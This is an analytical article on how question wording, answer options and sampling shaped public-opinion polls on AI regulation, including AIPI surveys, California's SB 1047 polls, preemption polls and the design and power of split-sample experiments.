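People who read a list tend to favour the options near the top, while people who hear one tend to favour those at the end. The effect is usually small. Joanne Miller and Krosnick studied the 1992 elections in Ohio, where the order of names differed between precincts, and found that candidates gained about 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first. Pollsters can cancel the effect by randomising the order.

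The AIPI toplines list ten pairs of competing policies, and in every pair the second policy got more support. If respondents saw the options in that order, any advantage for the top position would have helped the less popular policy, so order is unlikely to have produced any of these majorities.

### What a ban is up against

The ten pairs are forced choices, in which respondents picked one of two stated policies or said they were not sure. AIPI ran the survey on 10 and 11 June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels supplied by the company Cint. It weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. AIPI gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 540 people. A simple random sample of 1,007 would have a margin of 3.1 points, and weighting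 probably accounts for the difference.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) describes its research as independent, but its work also serves a campaign for regulation. In its January press release, *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network summed up voters' views with the words "that's why we need AI legislation now".

Three of the pairs in the June survey tested the same three approaches against one another:

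- **No regulation:** users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and companies producing AI models would face no additional rules.
- **Regulatory guardrails:** companies would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- **Ban:** building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal for the time being, until research had proved that it would be safe.

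Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred guardrails to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. Support for the ban was therefore 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered, and campaigners on either side could truthfully report the figure that suited them.

Because the same people answered all three questions, at most 21% can have chosen a ban both times. At least 42 of the 63 percentage points for a ban therefore came from people who preferred guardrails or weren't sure once guardrails were an option. This supports the view of AI Policy Institute researchers that the 63% was mainly a rejection of having no rules.

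Guardrails beat each of the other options in one-to-one contests, which voting theory calls being a Condorcet winner, but only among the three options that AIPI wrote. "No regulation" was a weak alternative because it put all the responsibility on users. Many people who dislike new rules would still want companies to answer for harm under existing law, and AIPI gave them no such option.

AIPI also writes that it paired each option with "its strongest objection", but this doesn't match the wording in the toplines. The description of no regulation gave no argument for it, such as faster medical research or competition with China. The description of the ban didn't mention what people might give up by waiting. Only the guardrails option named specific disasters that it would prevent. The 78% is probably close to the highest support that guardrails could get.

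Three more pairs repeated the exercise with data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose not to allow new ones in their community and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails on their AI systems, 38% chose not to allow them and 47% chose to allow them. The wording of the ban was identical both times, so the 19-point fall in support for it must come from the change of alternative or from the questions in between.

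The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for data centres with safety guardrails, but 47% is not a majority. Data centres with guardrails won a majority only in the remaining pair, where they beat data centres without rules by 73% to 6% and respondents could not reject data centres altogether.

The result also cannot show that people cared about safety in particular. AIPI's description of the guardrails included transparency rules and "job protections such as worker retraining or transition support", so someone could have switched mainly because they worried about jobs.

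Other pollsters asked about data centres without offering a rival policy. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Annenberg's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) put opposition at 61% in June and July. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in June on a poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, in which direct opposition was not yet a majority view. Annenberg's 61% is much closer to AIPI's 57% than to its 38%. Perhaps people who hear only "data center" picture one without special rules, though Annenberg surveyed adult citizens rather than likely voters and asked a different question.

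### Eight questions about federal oversight

AIPI also asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways and found majorities for it every time.

| What respondents considered | For oversight | Other side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice between two approaches** | | | |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Safety review or a focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
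| Formal review before release or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| **Support or oppose one proposal** | | | |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A formal safety review process | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

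Even in the least favourable version, supporters outnumbered opponents by about five to two, which suggests that the majority did not depend on one lucky phrase. The questions about the three proposals in the lower part of the table also included objections, such as red tape, slower innovation and too much government control.

However, the questions were about different policies, so the 19-point range between 59% and 78% doesn't measure a wording effect. The most popular of the three single proposals was a new law requiring companies to test their own models. In the least popular, government experts would do the testing, and the question described an arrangement the federal government was already working on with the companies. Compared with support for the company tests, support for the government tests was 16 points lower among Democrats, 13 points lower among independents and only 7 points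 lower among Republicans. Since 94% of the Democrats disapproved of President Trump's performance, some of them may have objected to his administration running the tests rather than to testing itself.

It is also unclear how AIPI assigned the questions. AIPI says it tested several topics with split-sample experiments, in which different respondents see different versions. But the crosstabs, which break down the results by group, show between 1,005 and 1,007 answers to each of these questions, so apparently everyone saw all eight (AI Policy Institute, 2026). People who had just supported one kind of review may have wanted to sound consistent when they reached the next, so the eight majorities are not independent evidence.

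The people who write a set of questions also limit how varied it is. All three questions about a single proposal gave the supporters' view before the opponents'. None of the eight questions mentioned how long a review might delay a useful product or what it would cost, and none offered existing law as the alternative. AIPI may not have meant to avoid difficult versions, but an opponent of regulation would have written different questions, and nobody can tell from this survey whether oversight would still get 59% with those.

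Surveys by other organizations support the claim that most Americans want more regulation, but they can't confirm a particular percentage for any of AIPI's eight questions. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland found majorities in both parties for five proposals before Congress, even though its respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

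### Three options for the states

AIPI gave respondents three options instead of two when it asked about preemption. 20% said states should be allowed to set their own AI regulations, 50% said states should be allowed to do so until Congress passes federal legislation, and 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI. The other 14% were not sure.

AIPI adds the 20% to the 50% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add the 16% to the 50% and report that 66% would let state authority end, either now or once Congress has acted. Both sums are correct, but the 50% in each chose a compromise that doesn't specify what the federal law would contain or whether states could go further than it requires, which are the main points in dispute.

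AIPI also calls preemption the "weakest-performing" proposal in the survey. It did badly, but the comparison is unfair because most of the other proposals were tested against only one alternative and preemption was tested against two. One of those was a compromise likely to attract people who would eventually accept federal control. To measure their views, a pollster could ask whether states should be able to keep stricter rules after Congress passes its own law.

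### An agency like the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. In 2023 two polls asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI in a similar way. Monmouth found 55% in favour, while Elsey and Moss found 70%. Elsey and Moss called their question "very similar" to Monmouth's, but the polls also differed in many other ways, so the small differences in wording may not be the reason for the gap.

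| | Monmouth | Elsey and Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 26–30 January 2023 | 14 April 2023 |
| Respondents | 805 adults from a random sample | 2,444 adults from the opt-in panel Prolific |
| Method | Telephone, with live interviewers | Online questionnaire |
| Adjustment | Weighting to census figures | Statistical model of the adult population |
| Attention checks | None reported | Two, and respondents had to pass both |
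| For the agency | 55% | 70% |
| Against | 41% | 21% |
| Don't know | 4%, only if volunteered | 9% |

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap, even though Monmouth's margin was 5.7 points. Differences in how people could say "don't know" don't explain it either, because Elsey and Moss recorded more of those answers, which should have left fewer people to support the agency. Monmouth's preceding questions, about job losses, cheating students and armed drones, would be more likely to raise support for regulation than to lower it.

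The date is a more plausible explanation, but a steady rise in support can't account for the results of both polls and two later ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and news coverage of AI risks grew. Yet Morning Consult's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans* (2023) reported only 54% support for a new federal AI agency in late May, after both polls. In September, VPA (2023), a policy group at Vanderbilt University, found 62% in favour of a federal agency to regulate the use of AI, in a question that didn't mention the FDA.

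The samples could also matter. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 favoured the agency, compared with just under half of older adults. An online panel with too many young people would therefore exaggerate support. Elsey and Moss adjusted for age, but older people who join online panels may still think differently from those who answer the telephone.

The comparison with the FDA may have had an effect of its own. Among Republicans, 36% supported the agency in Monmouth's poll, while 54% supported the one in VPA's, which didn't mention the FDA. The two polls also differed in date and method, so the 18-point gap is only a reason to test for an effect by putting both versions of the question into the same survey, with the same answer options and the same kind of respondents.

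Later pollsters asked people to choose between drug-style regulation and a specific alternative. In AIPI's survey, 68% chose a formal review, which the question compared to drug approval, over relying mostly on companies to test their own models. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation and preferred oversight like that of pharmaceuticals to industry self-regulation. People could give these answers just because they trusted the companies less than the government, whereas Monmouth's respondents had to want the agency itself to support it.

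## Describing a bill and its arguments: the California polls on SB 1047

Between May and September 2024, pollsters asked Californians at least six times about Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have set safety rules for the most powerful AI models. Support ranged from 28% to 77%. Legislators amended the bill during those months, but the pollsters' descriptions of it varied far more than the bill itself did.

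### Explaining a bill to people who have never heard of it

Most people don't know what SB 1047 is, so a pollster who gave only the bill's number would mostly collect non-attitudes. Adding the official title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would not help much, because people would have to judge the bill by words such as "safe" and "innovation". The pollster therefore has to explain what the bill would do, and the answers are then opinions about the bill as the pollster described it.

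A pollster who describes a bill in a few sentences has to leave out most of it. The wording can also make an included provision sound like a protection or a burden. For example, a pollster can write that the attorney general could hold a careless company accountable, or that a company could owe the state millions of dollars, and both may describe the same lawsuit.

Many pollsters also summarise what supporters and opponents argue. A question with one argument from each side can still favour one side, since a warning about biological weapons will probably move more people than a complaint about paperwork. The order may also matter, because the last argument is freshest in people's minds when they answer and the first can affect how they read the rest.

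Leaving out one side altogether is riskier still, because people often accept arguments on both sides. The Program for Public Consultation asked Americans about a proposal to test AI programs before their release. Very large majorities found the arguments in favour convincing, but smaller majorities also found four of the five arguments against convincing. Some people must have accepted arguments on both sides, and a pollster who gave them only one side could probably have swayed them toward it.

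### Push questions and push polls

A push question gives respondents information or arguments that favour one side and then asks for their opinion. Campaigns use push questions to test messages. A campaign can find out whether an attack on a bill would work by trying it on several hundred voters and counting how many oppose the bill afterwards.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, or AAPOR (2022), uses the term "push poll" for telemarketing disguised as a survey, in which callers spread a message to large numbers of voters rather than measure opinion. Roll Call's *Please Don’t Call It a Push Poll* (2017) makes the same distinction and treats push questions as a legitimate part of a survey of 500 to 1,000 people. AAPOR also accepts message testing, but judges it by the same standards as any other poll, including whether it contains false or misleading statements.

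A message test measures what people think after hearing the message. The result becomes misleading when a campaign publishes it as what voters already think. The Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 2* (2010) discusses an earlier case in which a campaign memo presented message-test results out of context.

### The bill and its pollsters

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 to guard against catastrophes such as mass deaths from a weapon AI had helped create, or over $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train or that a developer had spent more than $10 million modifying. Developers of those models would have had to take reasonable care in writing and following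 a safety plan, publish a redacted version of it, undergo a yearly outside audit, and be able to shut down all copies of the model under their control.

Earlier versions would have gone further by creating a state Frontier Model Division and letting the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The final version replaced the division with a smaller board and allowed such lawsuits only when critical harm had happened or was imminent, a change the AI company Anthropic had requested. The legislature passed this version in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

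Supporters of the bill were polling by May. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) told 800 likely voters that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards if the tests revealed a risk of catastrophe, such as disruption of the financial system, a shutdown of the power grid or biological weapons. The description mentioned no costs or objections, and 77% supported the proposal. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, had commissioned the poll. By the definition above, this was a push question in the bill's favour.

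AIPI, which also wanted regulation, gave arguments from both sides in its July poll and found 59% support. In late August, just before the final votes in the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision that had found 28% support and 46% opposition. Politico's California newsletter reported these figures, but Lovely writes that the Chamber did not at first publish the full results.

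After the wording became public, Wiener called it the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the passages on financial penalties. The survey contained a push question, but it was not a push poll as AAPOR defines the term, because it had only 1,005 interviews and covered several topics.

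AIPI then worked with a critic, Dean Ball, who helped to write the questions for a poll in mid-September. Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

### Three descriptions of one bill

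| | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster | AI Policy Institute | Bold Decision | AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball |
| Interviews | 1,000 Californians, 9 July | 1,005 likely voters, 9–12 August | 1,018 likely voters, 13–14 September |
| Stated margin of error | 5.2 points | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Create a state agency; fine startups that ignored its orders | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; allow lawsuits by the attorney general |
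| Case for the bill | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| Case against the bill | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving, lost investment and jobs | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI |
| Side presented last | Opponents | Opponents | Supporters |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
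| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neither | 22% not sure | 26% neutral | 13% |

The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains AIPI's toplines, including the July wording. AIPI described the bill mainly by its most popular parts, testing and liability, and left out the new state division and the yearly audits. It attributed several arguments to opponents, but one was that supporters were "fear mongering", which is more an accusation than a reason to vote no.

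*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the August wording. Respondents read that the law would make "small startup companies" risk fines of tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". This was misleading because a small startup would have had no duties under the bill unless it spent enormous sums on a model. The question also described an agency that would decide how AI models could be developed, but the bill left developers to work out the details of their own safety plans. The question didn't mention safety tests or catastrophes, so respondents couldn't learn from it why anyone had proposed the law.

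The question just before it also included an argument, that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Four in five said it was very or somewhat important. Respondents then read that SB 1047 could drive companies and jobs away.

The September question explained more about how the bill would work than the other questions did, and it gave the opponents' case first. But it presented the concern of people like Ball, who feared that the bill would harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and so strengthen the largest companies. It left out the Chamber's main objection, that companies and jobs would leave California.

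None of the three questions mentioned the $100 million threshold. That probably reduced support for the bill somewhat, since both AIPI in July and Bold Decision raised the worry that small companies would suffer, and respondents had no information to judge it by.

### How large the gap was

Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, was 59 − 20 = +39 in July and 28 − 46 = −18 in August, a difference of 57 points. Support alone differed by 31 points. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, which is about five times the combined margin of error of √(5.2² + 3.1²), or about 6 points.

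The two pollsters calculated their margins of error differently. Bold Decision's 3.1 points is the margin for a simple random sample of 1,005 people, with no allowance for weighting. AIPI's 5.2 points matches a simple random sample of only about 355, so AIPI presumably did allow for weighting. If Bold Decision's true margin were also 5.2 points, the combined margin would be about 7 points, and the gap would still be more than four times that.

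The comparison isn't an experiment, however, because the pollsters didn't randomly assign the two descriptions to people in the same survey. The polls also differed in their dates, samples, answer options and preceding questions. Other results help in judging how much these differences mattered.

Timing is the easiest explanation to rule out. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports that AIPI found 65% support and 25% opposition on 4 and 5 August, less than a week before Bold Decision began interviewing. AIPI found 70% support later that month. For timing to explain the difference, support would have had to fall sharply within days and then recover within about two weeks.

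The answer options can't explain the gap either. AIPI offered "not sure" in July, while Bold Decision offered "neutral" in the middle of a five-point scale. But even if all of Bold Decision's neutral respondents had supported the bill, support would have reached 54%, below AIPI's figure.

Differences between the samples are harder to rule out. AIPI still found 62% support when it polled likely voters in September, as Bold Decision had in August, so restricting the sample to likely voters probably wasn't the main reason their results differed. But the two firms may have recruited different kinds of people online.

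Most of the gap therefore probably came from what respondents read, including the question about jobs. The polls can't show which part mattered most, because the false impression about startups, the missing case for the bill and the promise of 11 million jobs all worked against the bill. The objection that companies would leave probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, because AIPI's July question included it too.

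In August, 28% of respondents supported the bill after reading only the case against it. In May, 23% did not support it after hearing only the case for it. If the two samples represented the same voters, the answers of the remaining 49% would have depended on the description. This is a rough estimate, and the real number could be higher or lower because the polls also differed in other ways.

Polls that described the bill similarly got similar results. YouGov's September poll for Economic Security Project Action, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), asked 1,136 registered voters across the country about the bill, using almost the same words as David Binder Research had used in May. It found 78% support, one point more than Binder, although it surveyed a different population four months later. People answered the question quite consistently, but they had very little other information about the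 bill.

### Support for the parts and support for the bill

AIPI's July poll produced a wide range of results from one group of respondents. Besides the question with arguments, AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill and about what politicians should do with it.

| July question | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety measures for advanced AI | 74% | 5% | 20% | 94% |
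| Require an emergency shutdown capability | 73% | 6% | 20% | 92% |
| Make developers liable for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | 20% | 89% |
| Create a Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 34% | 80% |
| The whole bill, after arguments | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| The governor should sign the bill | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% |
| State legislators should vote for the bill | 47% | 15% | 38% | 76% |

The wording favored the safety measures, because respondents were told that these were meant to prevent "hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety". They were told only that the new division would oversee compliance. As with the off switch, people were more willing to support a protection than the government body that would enforce it. But most of those who did not support the new division were unsure rather than opposed.

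Support fell from 59% for the bill to 47% for legislators voting for it. Opposition also fell, from 20% to 15%, so about three quarters of the people who took a side were in favour both times. The difference came from the "not sure" group, which grew from 22% to 38%. At least 12% of the sample supported the bill but did not say their legislators should vote for it. Perhaps they liked the idea but felt they knew too little to tell a legislator what to do. The voting question also came ten questions later, when people may have been tired or forgotten the details.

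Respondents also had to say whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option. Sixty percent chose "just right", 25% "not aggressive enough" and 14% "too aggressive". Since 38% had just said they were unsure how legislators should vote on the bill, many of these answers must have come from people with no clear opinion of it, and "just right" was the easiest answer to give.

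YouGov's national poll for Economic Security Project Action also included a question without a "not sure" option. YouGov first asked whether people supported the bill, and 78% did, 12% didn't and 10% were unsure. It then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, offering only those two answers. This time 80% chose signing, while opposition rose from 12% to 20%. If the people who had already taken a side didn't switch, most of the unsure people chose rejection.

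Because these results differ, a pollster can choose which ones to headline. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* listed the 74% support for safety measures among its key findings, but not the 53% for the new division or the 47% for legislators voting yes. It also reported 73% support for making companies test large models for catastrophic risks, while the toplines give 67%.

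### Who should regulate, California or Washington?

The results of the August and September polls also seemed to conflict on whether California should regulate AI at all. Bold Decision found that 51% of likely voters thought policies for the safe development of AI were best addressed at the federal level, 25% chose the state level and 24% didn't know. AIPI and Ball found that 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate.

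A voter could give both majority answers without changing their mind. Bold Decision asked which level of government was best, while AIPI and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress remained inactive. Many people would prefer a national law but accept a state law in the meantime. If the two samples are comparable, up to 17% of voters (51% minus 34%) could hold that view. Half of the respondents to AIPI's preemption question in June 2026 chose a similar compromise.

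The order of the questions may also have mattered. Bold Decision asked about the level of government right after telling people that a state law would bring fines and bureaucrats, which could have put them off state regulation. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked American adults in February and March 2026 who should take the lead, without arguments for either side, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% weren't sure. So the preceding question probably doesn't fully explain the preference for federal leadership in August. Rosenblatt's summary also overstated the result, with a heading that Californians wanted the federal government to set AI policies and "not California", although the question hadn't asked whether California should stay out.

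AIPI had asked a third version in July. It contrasted California leading on regulation with California avoiding "harsh regulations", and 57% chose leading while 16% chose avoiding them. None of the options let voters say they wanted the federal government to act.

### What wording agreed between opponents can settle

The most obvious complaint about the earlier polls was that each side could have rigged its question. Ball could hardly make that complaint about this poll, because he helped AIPI write the question. The bill still led by 37 points, so its majority did not depend on wording that only its supporters would have accepted. The lead was also close to July's 39 points, although this time the supporters' arguments came last and the opponents' arguments were different. This is reasonable evidence that a majority favoured the bill when people heard arguments from both sides.

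Despite the agreement, support varied between questions in the same poll. On the first question, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, which is the source of the "2.5x" in the press release's title. After reading a longer set of arguments, including the claim that legislation should deal with AI's current harms, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When AIPI and Ball named prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics, a ratio of about 1.5.

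The names seem to have affected the parties differently. Agreement with supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats between the question with longer arguments and the one with names, but barely changed among Republicans (46% to 47%). The critics named included two well-known Democrats, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, while the supporters included Elon Musk. This resembles the effect of party cues on answers about the invented Public Affairs Act. But the question with names also included new arguments about innovation and startups, so the names may not have been the only cause.

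Two opponents can also agree on a question that leaves out other people's concerns. Ball could speak for critics who worried about open-source AI, but the Chamber of Commerce would surely have insisted that the question mention jobs. A parent worried about chatbots or a worker worried about automation might have wanted different wording. Both writers were also policy specialists, and their agreement didn't guarantee that respondents understood "open-source AI" or "certifying compliance".

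A broader review can reduce the first of these problems. For its surveys on AI, the Program for Public Consultation (2024) had experts on each side of the debate read the entire text, including the background briefing, and revised it in response to their comments. It asked them to check that the arguments were the strongest in use, which should keep a pollster from giving one side a weak case. It also used a readability test to check that people with a high school education could follow the text. Experts can judge whether a description is fair, but pollsters still have to test it on respondents to find out whether they understand it.

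AIPI's collaboration also covered only the questions. AIPI still used online panels and weighted the results, and agreed wording can't correct a sample that underrepresents some group. It also can't show whether people would give the same answer a month later. Since few people had heard of the bill, 62% is best read as Californians' response after a short and fairly balanced introduction.

### Rival polls on later bills

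The pattern could easily have recurred in 2025, when California and New York both passed laws on powerful AI models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest developers to have safety protocols for severe risks (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). In May 2025, the firm Beacon Research surveyed 1,002 registered voters in the state and found 84% in favour and 8% against. *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* (Shelter, 2025), a sponsored article by Beacon's head, describes the bill much as Binder had described SB 1047, with companies testing for catastrophes such as power grid failures, adding reasonable safeguards, and answering to the attorney general if they didn't. The article does not give the question's wording.

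Newsom signed SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. Transformer's article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains that SB 53 dropped liability for catastrophic harm and focused on making large developers publish and follow their safety policies. Opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not appear to have published their own polls on either bill, so it is unknown whether a hostile description would have reversed the majority again.

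An AI company can also sponsor a poll whose results favour regulation. Anthropic paid for one in Massachusetts in June 2026. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reports that 75% of registered voters supported a package of state safety rules and 13% opposed it. Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047.

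Rival polls did appear over preemption. In June and November 2025, Morning Consult surveyed registered voters for TechNet, a technology industry group. Both surveys asked people to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and 50 states "mandating their own", and 71% chose the national policy each time. Opponents of preemption asked about taking power away from the states. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of voters polled in May opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In November, YouGov asked whether Congress should use a defence spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% opposed this and 19% supported it.

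Unlike the rival results on SB 1047, these results can all be correct. If the two November samples represented the same voters, at least 28% preferred a national policy and also opposed blocking the states (71% + 57% − 100%). Those views are compatible for anyone who wants Congress to set minimum rules that states can add to. Common Sense Media offered regulation by both levels of government, and 73% wanted it, but TechNet's question had no such option. TechNet's opponents asked about blocking the states without offering a national law in exchange.

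TechNet's own results suggest that many of its respondents weren't thinking of preemption. The two sides were arguing about how much states could still do, but in the November survey, *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

TechNet also repeated its main question at the end of each survey, after a series of statements about China, startups and the cost of following 50 sets of laws. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 76% in the June survey, published as TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), and from 71% to 75% in November. Both increases were small compared with the gap in the SB 1047 polls. This may be partly because people had already heard a case for a national standard before they first answered, and partly because they wanted their answers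 to be consistent.

A small change in a summary can matter more than all those arguments. In November, 68% of voters polled agreed with a statement that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities and should not set "national security standards" for AI. TechNet's list of key findings left out the word "national", so voters appeared to reject any state security standards for AI, a much more controversial view.

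In May 2026, the opponents' wording was slanted the other way. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports polls of likely voters in the districts of two members of Congress who had proposed a preemption bill. In the California district, 56% opposed efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic AI risks, as did 63% in the Massachusetts one. Few people want weaker protection from a catastrophe, but many of the same voters might well support "a single national standard".

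## Measuring wording effects with randomised experiments

The California polls on SB 1047 differed in their samples, dates and question order as well as their wording, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the gap in support came from the wording. A split-sample experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning each respondent in a single survey to see one of several versions of a question.

### Two versions of one question

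The AI Policy Institute's statement that companies "should not build" AI smarter than humans and the Future of Life Institute's that superintelligence "should be prohibited" differed in too many ways to show how much the demand for a law matters. A designer who wanted to know would write two statements that differ only in that respect:

> - Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.
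> - The law should prohibit companies from building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

Everything else has to match, including the answer options and the earlier questions. If only one version required scientific consensus, for example, the experiment could not separate the effect of that condition from the effect of the prohibition.

The survey software then gives each respondent one version at random. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party and even traits nobody measured, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. This works in an opt-in panel too, although the wording might have a different effect on people who don't join panels. Each person should see only one version, because someone who has just agreed with one statement may agree with the other to be consistent.

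Suppose 500 people see each version, and 82% agree that companies should not build such AI while 74% agree that the law should prohibit it. The margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500), or about 5 points, so the true effect is probably between 3 and 13 points. The designer should keep people who answered "not sure" in the calculation, because one version may make more people unsure than the other, and dropping them would then leave two groups that are no longer alike.

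The pollster should publish every version of the question, with its exact wording and the number of people who saw it. If a campaign tests five wordings on 200 people each, and true support is 60% for all of them, the highest result will be about 64% on average by chance alone. The campaign could then publish only that result. Registering the versions publicly before the survey begins makes it harder to hide the others.

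### How many people an experiment needs

Two groups rarely give exactly the same percentage, even when the wording makes no difference. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists, and the usual target is 80%. If the true percentages for two versions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed for each version is roughly:

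> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a difference between 60% and 65%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, which gives about 1,470 people per version. To detect a difference between 60% and 70%, it is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350. Smaller effects need much larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so telling 60% from 62% would take about 9,300 people per version.

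Most polls on AI policy interview about 1,000 people. Testing two versions of a question leaves 500 people for each, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of at least 8 or 9 points. With three versions, the difference must be about 10 points. Weighting increases the smallest detectable difference further. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey was about as precise as a random sample of 540 people, so splitting it in half would reliably detect only differences of at least 11 or 12 points.

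A poll of 1,000 people split between two versions of a question has only a 37% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. When it does detect the effect, it will exaggerate it, because a difference between groups of that size must reach about 6 points to be significant. If pollsters publish only their significant results, wording effects will look larger than they are.

Comparing wording effects between groups takes even more people. To detect whether a phrase moves Republicans 5 points further than it moves Democrats, a survey needs nearly 12,000 respondents, about four times as many as it needs to detect a 5-point effect in the whole population.

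### Three ways to ask about a pause

On 3 April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about it. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it.

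The question gave only the signatories' side, and critics on social media pointed out problems with the poll. YouGov responded with a split-sample experiment between 7 and 11 April, randomly assigning 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. One asked only whether people were for or against pausing some kinds of AI development for six months. Another repeated the original wording. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous social and economic benefits.

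Later that month, Elsey and Moss asked a similar question for Rethink Priorities. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and briefly described the opposing view of "other technology leaders". They also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose.

| Poll and information given | People | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
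| YouGov, 3 April: the letter | 20,810 | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: no arguments | about 333 | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: the letter | about 333 | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: the letter and its critics | about 333 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April: leaders on both sides | 2,444 | 51% | 25% | 67% |

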